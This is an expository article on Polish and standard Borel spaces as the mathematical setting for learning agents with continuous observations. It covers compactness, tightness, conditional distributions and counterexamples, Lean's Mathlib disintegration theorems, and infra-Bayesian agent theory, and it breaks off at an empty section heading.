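# Polish and standard Borel spaces as the setting for agents with continuous observations

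## Histories of observations and the spaces they live in

In the theory of artificial intelligence and in control theory, a learning agent is a system that acts, observes what follows and adapts its later actions to what it has observed. Polish spaces and standard Borel spaces are two classes of mathematical space that probability theorists use when outcomes can vary continuously, as a temperature or a position does. A theory of agents has to assign probabilities and expected rewards to every course of experience an agent might have, and these courses of experience form a space. Introductory treatments usually keep that space simple by allowing only finitely many possible observations. Engineers seldom model a robot's instruments that way, and some theorists have moved to more general spaces, where they need extra conditions or get weaker theorems.

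### Actions, observations and probabilities

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates the standard model with a bird that faces three levers. At each time-step the agent takes an action from a set A and then receives an observation from a set O. For the bird, A contains the levers and O contains "seeds" and "no seeds". A history is the resulting finite or infinite sequence of action-observation pairs, though Gelb uses "history" only for finite sequences and calls the infinite ones destinies. H denotes the set of finite histories and Ω the set of infinite ones.

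A policy π takes a finite history and returns a probability distribution over the next action. An environment μ takes a finite history and an action and returns a distribution over the next observation. In Gelb's example, Lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.9, Lever 2 with probability 0.5 and Lever 3 with probability 0.3, regardless of the history. The definition also covers a lever that gives seeds with probability 0.5 if the bird visited it last and with probability 1 otherwise.

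Policy and environment together fix the probability of every finite history by multiplication:

P(a₀, o₀, …, aₙ, oₙ) = ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · μ(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to n,

where hₜ is the history before step t. A bird that starts by tossing a coin between Levers 1 and 2 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 of living through "Lever 1, no seeds".

Theorists usually model open-ended agents with no last time step and score them by a discounted total such as (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ L(oₜ), where L is the loss at one step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later losses less weight. This total is a function on Ω, the space of infinite histories, so its expected value requires a probability distribution on Ω. Even with two possible observations, Ω is uncountable, and if a lever pays out at random, each infinite history typically has probability zero. Listing the probability of each history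 therefore can't specify the distribution, and one has to say which *sets* of histories receive probabilities. A theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea then gives exactly one distribution on Ω that agrees with the product formula at every finite length, provided that the policy and the environment depend measurably on the past.

This much works in great generality. For planning, a theorist may also want to take limits of policies or find the worst distribution in a set of candidates, and whether these operations succeed depends on further structure in Ω.

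### The vocabulary of spaces

A *metric* assigns a distance to every pair of points. The distance is zero exactly when the two points are the same, is equal in both directions, and is never greater than the length of a detour through a third point. For the bird's histories, a convenient metric is d(h, h′) = γᵗ, where t is the first step at which h and h′ differ. With γ = ½, two histories that first differ at step 10 are less than a thousandth apart. This metric works badly for a thermometer, because first readings of 20.00 and 20.01 degrees would be as far apart as first readings of 20 and 90. A metric for continuous readings can instead add up the distances between corresponding readings, with each distance capped at 1 and multiplied by a weight that shrinks over time, such as 2⁻ᵗ.

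A set is open if, for each of its points, it contains all points within some positive distance of that point. The collection of open sets is the space's topology, and quite different metrics can produce the same topology.

A metric space is *complete* if it contains the limit of every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. The real line ℝ is complete, but the set of fractions is not, because the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … converges to √2, which is not a fraction. A space is *separable* if it has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. ℝ is separable because the fractions are such a set, and for the same reason a computer can store an approximation to any real number, to any desired accuracy, with finite data.

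A space is *compact* if every collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that still covers it. In a metric space, this is equivalent to every sequence having a convergent subsequence. The interval [0,1] is compact, but the real line is not, since no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Compactness matters for planning because a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact space attains its maximum and minimum. Without compactness, the function may approach a bound without reaching it, so there may be no best policy.

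A *Polish space* is a separable space whose topology comes from some complete metric, which need not be the usual one. For example, the open interval (0,1) is not complete under the ordinary distance, because the Cauchy sequence ½, ⅓, ¼, … converges to 0, which is outside the interval. But the metric obtained by stretching the interval onto the whole real line is complete and gives the same open sets, so (0,1) is Polish. Compact metric spaces, ℝ and the natural numbers ℕ are also Polish. Countable products of Polish spaces are Polish, so Ω is Polish whenever A and O are.

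*Borel sets* are the sets built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Probability distributions on these spaces assign probabilities to the Borel sets. For example, the event that a sensor reads above 0.9 infinitely often is a Borel set of histories, though it is neither open nor closed. It is the intersection, over all steps n, of the events "some reading after step n exceeds 0.9", and each of these is a countable union of the open events "the reading at step m exceeds 0.9" with m > n.

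A *standard Borel space* is a Borel subset of a Polish space, taken with its measurable sets but without its topology. For example, the rational numbers are not Polish in their usual topology, but they are a standard Borel space because they form a Borel subset of ℝ. By a theorem of Kuratowski, any two uncountable standard Borel spaces are isomorphic as measurable spaces, so [0,1] and ℝ are equivalent once their topologies are ignored.

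Finally, a *kernel* is a measurable rule that assigns a probability distribution to each input. For example, a thermometer with random error is a kernel that maps the true temperature x to a bell-shaped distribution of readings centred on x. Policies and environments are also kernels. When A and O are finite, there are only countably many finite histories, so every rule is measurable. With real-valued observations, there are uncountably many finite histories, and the measurability requirement excludes some rules.

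### Which observations keep histories compact

The table sorts four kinds of observation, with a finite set of actions throughout.

| Observation | Example | Varies continuously? | Infinite histories compact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol from a finite alphabet | Seeds or no seeds | No | Yes |
| Bounded sensor, values in [0,1] | Brightness of a pixel | Yes | Yes |
| Count, values in ℕ | Messages waiting in a queue | No | No |
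| Unbounded reading, values in ℝ | Position along a line | Yes | No |

The last column follows because the space Ω of infinite histories is compact exactly when the set A of possible actions and the set O of possible observations are both compact. If A and O are compact, then so is Ω, because it is a product of copies of them and any product of compact spaces is compact (Tychonoff's theorem). Conversely, if Ω is compact, then so is O, because the first observation is a continuous function of the history and a continuous image of a compact space is compact. The same reasoning applies to A.

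The important distinction is whether the space of histories is compact, rather than whether the observations are continuous. A camera with a million pixels, each with a brightness in [0,1], has a compact space of histories. An agent that counts messages does not, even though its observations are discrete. Its first observation could be 1, 2, 3, and so on, and a sequence of histories that begin with these successive values has no convergent subsequence. Continuous observations do add one difficulty, whether or not they are bounded, because a policy must then be defined on an uncountable set of finite histories.

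All four history spaces in the table are Polish and uncountable, so by Kuratowski's theorem they are isomorphic as standard Borel spaces. Their Borel structure alone therefore does not distinguish the second row from the fourth. Whether this matters depends on what the theory uses compactness for.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Much of the recent argument about these spaces comes from one research programme. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes the programme's goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, in which researchers could prove that a particular AI design is aligned or unaligned under clearly stated assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel pursue it in a small group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Kosoy's funding page for the group, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists the analysis of threats from unaligned agents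 among the intended applications.

The programme starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. The strongest guarantees for such agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Kosoy argues that a realistic agent cannot count on this, because the world is too complex to be captured by hypotheses simple enough to compute with. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa add that the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are even more complex. They propose looking instead for some property of the environment that is simple enough to learn. For example, an agent that receives a stream of bits might learn that every other bit is 0, even if it cannot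 predict the remaining bits.

The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions under which the property holds, which is closed and convex. A non-empty closed convex set of distributions is called a *credal set*, and infra-Bayesian agents use such sets where Bayesian agents use single distributions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probability distributions describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot can only narrow people's behaviour down to a set of distributions, and what people do may depend on how the robot has treated them before.

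An agent with a credal set Ψ has no single expected reward to maximise. Appel and Kosoy define the expectation of a function f as the worst case,

E_Ψ[f] = min { E_μ[f] : μ ∈ Ψ },

and the agent chooses the action or policy for which this number is highest. This is the *maximin* rule. Suppose a bird knows only that one lever pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. Maximin compares 0.2 with 0.4 and picks the second lever. A Bayesian bird that spread its belief evenly over each range would compare 0.55 with 0.45 and pick the first.

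Worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic to be useful when the credal set is very large. If every distribution is possible, every action has the same bad worst case, so the maximin rule gives no basis for choosing between them. But the agent is supposed to learn. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret (the shortfall from the maximin reward) against every hypothesis in its class will get about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more. Several hypotheses can be true together, since "every other bit is 0" is compatible with tighter constraints, and an agent in a favourable environment can use the tighter ones to get more reward.

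Credal sets are slightly too simple for an agent that updates its beliefs. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with a fair coin that the agent sees before it says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, the agent earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, and when the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan under maximin is to always say "tails", which guarantees 0.5, whereas answering truthfully guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent only conditions each environment on that, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To fix this, the agent also keeps track of what the tails case contributes to its expected reward under the plan, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in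 the second. With these constants added, "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and "heads" 0.25. An *inframeasure* generalises the credal set in this way, as the worst case over a set of measures that are each paired with a constant.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents in an environment with uncertainty that the agent could not reduce to probabilities. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, where the choice of space hardly arises, and it stores its beliefs as a finite list of measures and constants.

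The minimum in the definition of E_Ψ[f] may not exist when outcomes are unbounded. For example, if the observation is a natural number n, the reward is 1/(n + 1), and the credal set contains every distribution on ℕ, then the expected reward is always positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no distribution minimizes it. This cannot happen on a compact space with a continuous reward.

Researchers use three settings. In finite alphabets and other compact spaces, short, standard arguments show that worst cases and optimal policies exist. Polish spaces with continuous rewards also allow observations that are counts or unbounded readings, with compactness replaced by a weaker condition on the agent's beliefs, called compact almost-support. Control theorists who use standard Borel spaces give up topology to allow discontinuous policies and rewards, but they must accept policies that are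 only nearly optimal and deal with analytic sets, which need not be Borel.

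## What separability and completeness each provide

A Polish space must be separable and have a complete metric that produces its topology, and neither condition implies the other. The rational numbers are separable, but no complete metric produces their usual topology. An uncountable set in which any two different points lie at distance 1 is complete, because a sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another must eventually stay at a single point. It is not separable, because a dense subset has to contain every point and so cannot be countable. Different theorems about agents fail on these two kinds of space.

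### Separability and the events in a history

There are two natural ways to decide which sets of histories receive probabilities. The step-by-step way starts from events such as "the first observation is in A and the second is in B", where A and B are Borel sets. The smallest *σ-algebra* (a collection of sets closed under complements and countable unions) that contains all these events is the *product σ-algebra*, and Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem provides a distribution on it. The other way starts from the open subsets of Ω, the space of whole histories, and forms its Borel sets. Continuous reward functions are measurable with respect to these Borel sets, but if some of them lie outside the product σ-algebra, a continuous reward may have no expected value even though the policy and the environment are well defined.

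When the observation and action spaces are separable, the Borel sets of histories are the same as the sets in the product σ-algebra. Each space has a countable dense subset, so there are countably many balls of rational radius centered on its points, and every open set in the space is a union of these balls. An open set of histories is then a union of sets that restrict finitely many steps, each to one of these balls. There are only countably many such sets, so the union is countable and belongs to the product σ-algebra. All other Borel sets belong to it too, because they are generated from open sets by complements and countable unions.

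A continuous reward can fail to be measurable when the observation space is not separable. Suppose an observation can be any set of real numbers, and any two different observations lie at distance 1. There are more such observations than real numbers. The event D that the second observation repeats the first is open, and a reward of 1 for a repetition and 0 otherwise is continuous. But D is not in the product σ-algebra, so the reward is not measurable with respect to it. MacIver (2006), in *Journal of Obscure Results 1*, presents this fact about D as "Nedoma's pathology", and it holds for every set with more elements than the continuum, whichever σ-algebra it carries.

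The proof uses the fact that any given member of the product σ-algebra can be built from countably many products A₁ × B₁, A₂ × B₂, …. For each observation x, let a sequence of zeros and ones record which of the sets A₁, A₂, … contain x. There are only as many such sequences as real numbers, so two different observations x and y must share one. A set built from these products then contains (x, y) if and only if it contains (y, y). D contains (y, y) but not (x, y), so it cannot be built this way. *Can We Deduce Separability of a Space from Its Product sigma Algebra* (2025) draws the same conclusion for every Hausdorff space of this size (one in which any two points have non-overlapping open sets around them), because D is closed in such a space and therefore Borel.

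No sensor reports arbitrary sets of real numbers, so this failure has little bearing on engineering. Appel requires separability for a more practical reason, that a computer cannot otherwise approximate every point with finite data. There are only countably many finite strings of symbols, so they can describe only countably many points. If those points come arbitrarily close to every point of a space, the space is separable.

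Whether a space is separable can depend on the choice of distance. For example, the distance between two infinite sequences of zeros and ones can be defined as the largest gap between corresponding entries. Any two different sequences are then at distance 1, so the space is not separable and most sequences have no finite approximation. If later entries count for less, as in the metrics for histories introduced earlier, a long enough initial segment determines a sequence to within any chosen error, so the space is separable and even compact. Computation requires more than separability, because a program must also be able to calculate the distances between its approximating points. Separability is also used later as a condition for learning.

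### Compact sets that carry nearly all the probability

Separability and completeness together give a partial substitute for compactness. Every probability distribution μ on a Polish space X is *tight*, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set K ⊆ X with μ(K) ≥ 1 − ε.

To prove it, fix a complete metric and a countable dense set. For each n, the closed balls of radius 1/n around its points cover X, so finitely many of them have a union Fₙ with probability at least 1 − ε/2ⁿ. Let K be the intersection of all the Fₙ. The parts left out have total probability at most ε/2 + ε/4 + … = ε, so μ(K) ≥ 1 − ε.

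It remains to show that K is compact. Any sequence in K has infinitely many terms in a single ball of radius 1, because finitely many such balls cover K. Infinitely many of those terms lie in a single ball of radius ½, and so on. Choosing one term at each stage, always further along the sequence, gives a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. This subsequence has a limit because the space is complete, and the limit is in K because K is closed.

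The proof uses separability to cover the space with countably many balls and completeness to show that the subsequence converges. For an agent that counts messages, the compact sets of first observations are the finite sets. If the count n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the values 0 to 9 have total probability above 0.999.

For whole histories, a fixed bound on the readings can fail. Suppose a sensor reports independent standard normal readings. Some reading will almost surely exceed any fixed bound eventually, but a slowly growing bound can hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε. Let the bound at step t be rₜ = √(2 ln(2ᵗ⁺²/ε)). The chance that the reading at step t falls outside [−rₜ, rₜ] is at most 2e^(−rₜ²/2) = ε/2ᵗ⁺¹, and these chances add up to at most ε over all steps. With ε = 0.01, the bound is about 3.5 at step 0 and only about 12.3 at step 100. The histories that stay within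 these bounds form a product of closed intervals, which is compact.

The theorem applies to each distribution separately. For example, the distributions that put all their mass on 1, on 2, on 3 and so on each have a compact set of probability 1. But every compact set of natural numbers is finite, so any one compact set has probability zero under all but finitely many of these distributions. An infra-Bayesian agent plans against a whole set of distributions, so the Polish-space version of the theory adds compact almost-support as a separate condition.

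Without completeness, even a single distribution can fail to be tight. The standard example uses a subset N of [0,1] with outer Lebesgue measure 1 and inner measure 0, meaning that every Borel subset of [0,1] containing N has measure 1 and every Borel set inside N has measure 0. To construct N, we use the axiom of choice to put the uncountable closed subsets of [0,1] in a transfinite list no longer than the continuum. From each set in turn, we pick two unused points, putting one in N and keeping the other out. This is possible because each set has as many points as the continuum. Every Borel set of positive measure contains a closed set of positive measure, so it has points both inside and outside N.

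With the ordinary distance, N is a separable metric space whose Borel sets are the sets A ∩ N with A Borel in [0,1]. Setting μ(A ∩ N) = λ(A) defines a probability distribution on N. Every compact subset of N is also a closed subset of [0,1]. Since it lies inside N, its length is 0, and so is its probability under μ.

Completeness is sufficient but not necessary for tightness. For example, the rational numbers are not complete in their usual metric, but every distribution on them is tight because finitely many rationals carry nearly all its mass. Fremlin (2015), in *Topologies and measures II*, proves tightness for Hausdorff spaces whose open sets are all "K-analytic", a class that includes every Borel subset of a Polish space with its inherited topology. The set N is not Borel, so the guarantee for Borel subsets does not cover it.

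For non-separable observations, the mismatch between the two collections of events is a clearer problem than the possible loss of tightness. On a set whose points all lie at distance 1 from one another, the compact sets are the finite sets, so a counterexample to tightness would be a distribution, defined on all subsets, that gives every single point probability zero. If ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent, it cannot prove that such a distribution exists on any set.

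### Conditioning on an exact reading

An agent that receives one of finitely many signals can update its beliefs by dividing one probability by another. This fails for a continuous reading, because each exact value usually has probability zero. Suppose a room's temperature is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 1, and a thermometer adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reading of exactly 22 has probability zero, but there is still a sensible conditional distribution for the temperature, which is normal with mean 21 and variance ½.

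In general, let the agent learn a value y in a space Y and form beliefs about a value z in a space Z. A *conditional distribution* is a kernel K from Y to Z such that

P(y ∈ B and z ∈ C) = ∫_B K(y, C) P_Y(dy)

for all measurable B and C, where P_Y is the distribution of y alone. Finding K means splitting a joint distribution into the distribution of y and a rule for z given y, and mathematicians call this *disintegration*. Besides updating beliefs, it recovers an environment from a distribution over histories, with y as the history and current action and z as the next observation.

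For a single event C, the Radon-Nikodym theorem gives a suitable function K(·, C), which is unique only up to a set of values y with probability zero. K(y, ·) must also be a probability distribution, which requires certain relations to hold between the functions for different events. Each relation may fail on a different set of probability zero, and uncountably many such sets can together cover Y.

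If Z is a standard Borel space, countably many requirements are enough. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) explains the argument. Z is isomorphic, as a measurable space, to a Borel subset of the real line, so we can treat z as a real number. We then only need the conditional probability that z ≤ q for each rational q. These probabilities must increase with q, tend to 0 and 1 at the two ends, and be continuous from the right. Each requirement holds for almost every y, and because there are countably many, they all hold outside a single set of probability zero. The resulting function of q extends to all real numbers and determines a distribution. *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles* (2026) also sketches why the conditional distribution is essentially unique: two conditional distributions that agree on a countable generating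 collection of events agree on all events.

The set N shows what can happen outside standard Borel spaces. Take [0,1] and enlarge its Borel sets by adding N as an event. The new σ-algebra 𝒢 consists of all sets of the form (A ∩ N) ∪ (B ∖ N), with A and B Borel. Define

P((A ∩ N) ∪ (B ∖ N)) = (λ(A) + λ(B))/2.

This value does not depend on which A and B we use to write the set. If A and A′ have the same intersection with N, they differ only on a Borel set outside N, which has length 0 because N has outer measure 1. If B and B′ agree outside N, they differ only on a Borel set inside N, which has length 0 because N has inner measure 0. The same reasoning shows that P is countably additive. Taking A = B gives P(A) = λ(A), so P agrees with length on the Borel sets. *Supermartingales as Radon-Nikodym densities and related measure extensions* (2013) uses sets of the same form to extend a measure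 by one new event.

Suppose now that an agent learns a point x of [0,1] through its Borel sets, and wants a conditional distribution K(x, ·) on 𝒢.

1. For every Borel set C, P(N ∩ C) = λ(C)/2, which is half the probability of C. The conditional probability K(x, N) must therefore equal ½ for almost every x.
2. For every interval I with rational endpoints, K(x, I) must be 1 if x is in I and 0 if it is not, for almost every x. There are countably many such intervals, so this holds for all of them at once for almost every x. The intervals that contain x shrink to the single point x, so K(x, ·) puts all its mass on x.
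3. A distribution with all its mass on x gives N probability 1 if x is in N and probability 0 if it is not. This contradicts the value ½ in the first step, so no conditional distribution exists.

Adding a single event is enough to cause this failure. Berti, Dreassi and Rigo state that conditional distributions exist if the σ-algebra is countably generated, meaning that countably many of its sets generate the rest, and P is "perfect". 𝒢 is still countably generated, but P is not perfect. For the Borel sets of a separable metric space, perfect is equivalent to tight, and 𝒢 is the collection of Borel sets of such a space, obtained by placing N and its complement side by side as two separate pieces. A compact subset of either piece has length 0, so every compact set has probability zero under P. P is therefore not tight, and so not perfect, which is why the conditional distribution does not exist.

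A similar defect can prevent a theorist from combining two models of one system. A labelled Markov process moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend on an action. With Borel σ-algebras on suitable spaces, two processes that have a common simplification are both simplifications of some third process. *Semipullbacks of labelled Markov processes* (2017) shows that this can fail on [0,1] with other σ-algebras. In its example, the shared σ-algebra contains only the countable sets and their complements. Two processes add the event V = [0, ½] and give it different probabilities. They cannot both be simplifications of a third process, because it would have to assign both probabilities to the same event.

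These examples are artificial, and the construction of N depends on the axiom of choice. They show why a theorist should state the standard Borel assumption, which excludes almost no realistic sensors.

### What a computer-checked proof assumes

Mathlib is the mathematical library of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its theorems must state all their assumptions, so they show what a working proof of disintegration uses. For a single finite measure on Y × Z, Mathlib's *Existence of disintegration of measures and kernels for standard Borel spaces* requires only Z, the space of the quantity that the agent is trying to predict, to be non-empty and standard Borel. Y can be any measurable space. This fits the counterexample, in which the agent conditions on the ordinary Borel sets of [0,1] and the enlarged σ-algebra 𝒢 is on the predicted side. Hirata's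 *Disintegration Theorem* (2023) makes the same assumption in Isabelle, which also checks proofs by computer.

Mathlib also covers a family of joint distributions that depends on a parameter x in a space X, such as the size of the thermometer's error. The conditional distribution must then depend measurably on x and y together, and Mathlib requires that either X is countable or Y has a countably generated σ-algebra. Degenne explains that if X is countable, one can construct the conditional distribution for each x separately and combine the results. If X is uncountable, the separate results may not combine measurably. The proof instead uses countably many sets that generate the events in Y, starting from finite partitions of Y, where conditional probabilities can be found by ordinary division.

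An older version of Mathlib, documented in its *Disintegration of measures on product spaces*, required the user to supply a Polish topology on Z. The current version requires only that a suitable one exists. Conditioning thus depends on the measurable sets of Z, not on any particular notion of closeness between its points. Even the standard Borel assumption is stronger than necessary. Reis (2025), in *Conditional measures / disintegration*, asked Mathlib's contributors about a more general theorem from a textbook by Bogachev, which assumes a countably generated σ-algebra and a "compact approximating class", a family of sets that behave enough like compact sets and approximate every event from inside.

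### Constructions that stay inside the class

Modeling agents involves building new spaces from the space of observations, and each new space needs the same properties as the original. The table lists common constructions from Polish spaces, where subsets have the subspace topology.

| Construction | Polish? | Standard Borel? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable product | Yes | Yes | Infinite histories |
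| Open subset | Yes | Yes | Histories in which some reading exceeds 0.9 |
| Closed subset | Yes | Yes | Histories in which no reading exceeds 0.9 |
| Borel subset | Not always | Yes | Histories in which only finitely many readings exceed 0.9 |
| Space of probability distributions | Yes | Yes | Possible beliefs about the next observation |
| Continuous image | Not always | Not always | First observations that can begin a history in a given Borel set |
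| Product of uncountably many copies of ℝ | No | No | A reading at every instant of continuous time |

An open subset U of a Polish space is also Polish. As in the earlier example of the interval (0,1), the proof changes the metric. It replaces d(x, y) with d(x, y) + |1/r(x) − 1/r(y)|, where r(x) is the distance from x to the complement of U. Infra-Bayesian updating relies on this result.

Probability distributions μₙ on a Polish space converge to μ if the expected value of every bounded continuous function under μₙ converges to its expected value under μ. With this notion of convergence, the space of distributions is separable, because distributions with rational probabilities on finitely many points of a countable dense set come arbitrarily close to all the others. It also has a complete metric, due to Prokhorov, so it is Polish. The same is then true of the space of distributions over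 distributions, which a Bayesian agent uses when it is uncertain which probabilities govern its observations. The agent can therefore condition on data to obtain a posterior distribution over those probabilities.

Uncountable products are a limitation for models in continuous time, where an observation may be a whole curve of readings. The space of all functions from [0,1] to ℝ is such a product, and it is neither Polish nor standard Borel. Theorists therefore usually restrict the curves. For example, the continuous functions on [0,1] form a Polish space when the distance between two curves is the largest gap between them.

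## The case for staying with finite or compact spaces

Most sensors report values from a finite list. A digital thermometer that covers −40 to 125 degrees in steps of 0.01 has 16,501 possible readings, and a 16-bit converter has 65,536. Even a message counter has a largest value, because its memory holds a fixed number of bits. A theory limited to such readings still covers everything these instruments can report. If the set of actions is also finite, the infinite histories form a compact space, and proofs about planning become short. A theorist who wants 20.00 and 20.01 degrees to count as close can let the reading be any number in [−40, 125], which is an infinite set but still compact.

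A similar argument applies to actions. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2015) point out in *Asymptotic Optimality of Finite Approximations to Markov Decision Processes with Borel Spaces* that a controller cannot send an arbitrary real number to a motor over a channel of limited capacity, but it can send an element of a finite set.

### Worst cases, best policies and the order of moves

Suppose the space X of histories is compact and the reward f is continuous. Then the set of all probability distributions on X is compact, with convergence tested on continuous functions as before. A credal set is a closed subset of this set, so it is compact too. The expected reward E_μ[f] is continuous in μ, so it attains a minimum on the credal set, which means a worst case exists.

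The argument that a best policy exists is just as short when A and O are finite. A deterministic policy is a table that assigns one of finitely many actions to each of countably many finite histories. Any sequence of tables has a subsequence in which the first entry is constant, which has a further subsequence in which the second entry is also constant, and so on. The first table of the first subsequence, the second table of the second, and so on form a sequence in which every entry is eventually constant. The space of these policies is therefore compact.

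The last step is to show that the worst-case value changes continuously with the policy. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets* does this for infra-Bayesian hypotheses by cutting histories off at a time T. If two policies agree up to time T, then in any given environment they assign the same probability to each of the finitely many possible sequences of events up to T. Two histories that share such a sequence are at most γᵀ apart in the metric d(h, h′) = γᵗ, so a function that changes no faster than this distance varies by at most γᵀ between them. Its expected values under the two policies therefore differ by at most γᵀ, which is less than 0.00003 for γ = 0.9 and T = 100. This bound is the same for every environment, so the worst-case value also changes by at most γᵀ. Since the space of policies is compact, a maximin policy exists.

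This proof uses the finiteness of the observation space, and compactness would not be enough. With finitely many observations, there are finitely many histories up to time T, and a convergent sequence of policies eventually agrees with its limit on all of them. If an observation can be any number in [0,1], there are uncountably many histories of length one. A sequence of policies can then converge at each history without ever agreeing with its limit on all of them.

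Compactness also lets a theorist switch the order in which two opponents move without changing the result. Suppose two players each write down a natural number and the larger number wins. If one player has to announce a strategy first, even a random one, the other can pick a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the numbers are capped at 100, both players write 100 and the order doesn't matter. Sion's minimax theorem guarantees that the order doesn't matter when the strategy sets are convex, at least one is compact, and the payoff meets mild conditions on its shape and continuity.

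### Where infra-Bayesian work uses the assumption

Theories of idealised agents usually start with finite or compact spaces. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known idealised Bayesian agent, reads and writes symbols from finite alphabets. The first full treatment of inframeasures assumed compact metric spaces.

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, used compactness to build a forecaster with countably many hypotheses, each a convex set of distributions over infinite sequences of observations. The observation at each step lies in a compact Polish space, which may differ from one step to the next. For example, if a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, a hypothesis might require only that each value has probability at least 0.1 at every step. This fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. Kosoy proved that if the true distribution belongs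 to one of the sets, the forecasts almost surely converge to what that set allows, given the observations so far.

The forecaster works like a bookmaker. A bet β assigns a number β(μ, x) to each forecast μ and outcome x, and the gambler's profit is β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)]. Kosoy's first lemma shows that for each continuous bet there is a forecast μ under which no outcome gives the gambler a profit. This holds if μ puts all its probability on outcomes where β(μ, ·) is largest, because the expected value then equals the maximum. These outcomes depend on μ itself, so Kosoy uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem to show that such a μ exists. The theorem requires a compact set of forecasts, and β(μ, ·) must reach its maximum. Both conditions follow from the compactness of the outcome space.

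The lemma fails for an agent that counts messages. Suppose a bet pays n/(n + 1) when the count is n, whatever the forecast. Its expected value is below 1 under every forecast, so a large enough count always makes a profit. The bookmaker can keep this profit below 0.001 by forecasting a count of 999 with certainty, and could keep the total loss finite by allowing a smaller loss in each successive round. In this example, compactness is needed for an exact answer but not for a nearly exact one.

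Kosoy's second lemma makes the forecast depend measurably on past observations. Several forecasts may be suitable for the same history and bet, so Kosoy chooses among them using a selection theorem of Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski. The theorem requires that, for every open set U of forecasts, the set of histories and bets for which some suitable forecast lies in U be measurable. Compactness helps again here, because the projection of a closed set along a compact space is closed. Without compactness, the projection may be an analytic set that is not Borel. With finite observation sets, every rule for choosing a forecast is measurable, so this step needs no theorem.

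Finite observations also make it easier to update a set of distributions. After a finite history, one can condition every distribution that gives the history positive probability and then take the closure of the results. This does not work for exact continuous readings, so Kosoy asks instead for a "regular upper bound", a family of convex sets, one for each history, that has a closed graph and almost always contains the true conditional distribution. Such a family may be too large to be informative, since the set of all distributions always qualifies. For readings in a compact subset of ℝᵈ, Kosoy constructs a better family by conditioning on ever smaller balls around the reading.

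Appel and Kosoy rely on finite sets more directly. Their estimator is a prediction market in which each model is a bettor. After an observation o, the market multiplies each bettor's wealth by a factor that includes √(μ(o)/m(o)), where μ(o) is the bettor's probability for o and m(o) is the market's. A true model reliably profits while the market's probabilities differ from its own, which cannot continue indefinitely because total wealth is constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared error against a true model is at most ln(2|H|/δ), where |H| is the number of models in the class H (not the set of histories). For a million models and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 19, however many rounds there are.

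A computer can run this estimator if the sets of observations and models are both finite. To avoid dividing by zero, Appel and Kosoy include a bettor that gives every observation the same probability, which is impossible on ℕ. For an infinite class of models, they choose N(ε) models such that every model in the class is within ε of one of them, then widen each chosen model to cover its neighbours. The error over T rounds is then at most 2 ln(2N(ε)/δ) + 8Tε², for the best choice of ε. They prove this bound only for finite observation sets.

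Appel and Kosoy use Sion's theorem in a different place. They measure the difficulty of a learning problem by the regret that an agent must risk against models it cannot yet tell apart from its estimate. This limit on what the agent can distinguish can be replaced by a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, provided that a minimum over multipliers can be exchanged with a maximum over mixtures of models. Sion's theorem is used to justify the exchange. The multiplier can be any non-negative number, so its range is not compact, and Appel and Kosoy instead assume that the class of models is compact. The proof of their main regret bound does not need the exchange.

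A finite set of observations can still be very large. In one of Appel and Kosoy's applications, a class of bandit problems with linear constraints, the regret bound depends on the problem's dimensions and two geometric constants. The number of observations does not appear in the bound, so a finer grid would not directly worsen it, though it might change the constants. In their other application, the states and actions are finite but each reward can be any number in [0,1]. They had to design a separate estimator for this case because the class of models is infinite-dimensional.

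Compactness alone has not always been enough. Researchers tried to express infra-Bayesian hypotheses in a logical language interpreted on compact Polish spaces, where "and" takes the intersection of two sets of measures. This operation is not continuous. For example, "the reading is exactly 0.5" contradicts "the reading is exactly 0.5 + 1/n", so the intersection is empty for every n, but it is not empty in the limit, where the two beliefs are the same. The researchers found no interpretation that worked for the full language, and had only a weaker version for finite sets.

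### Replacing a continuous problem with a grid

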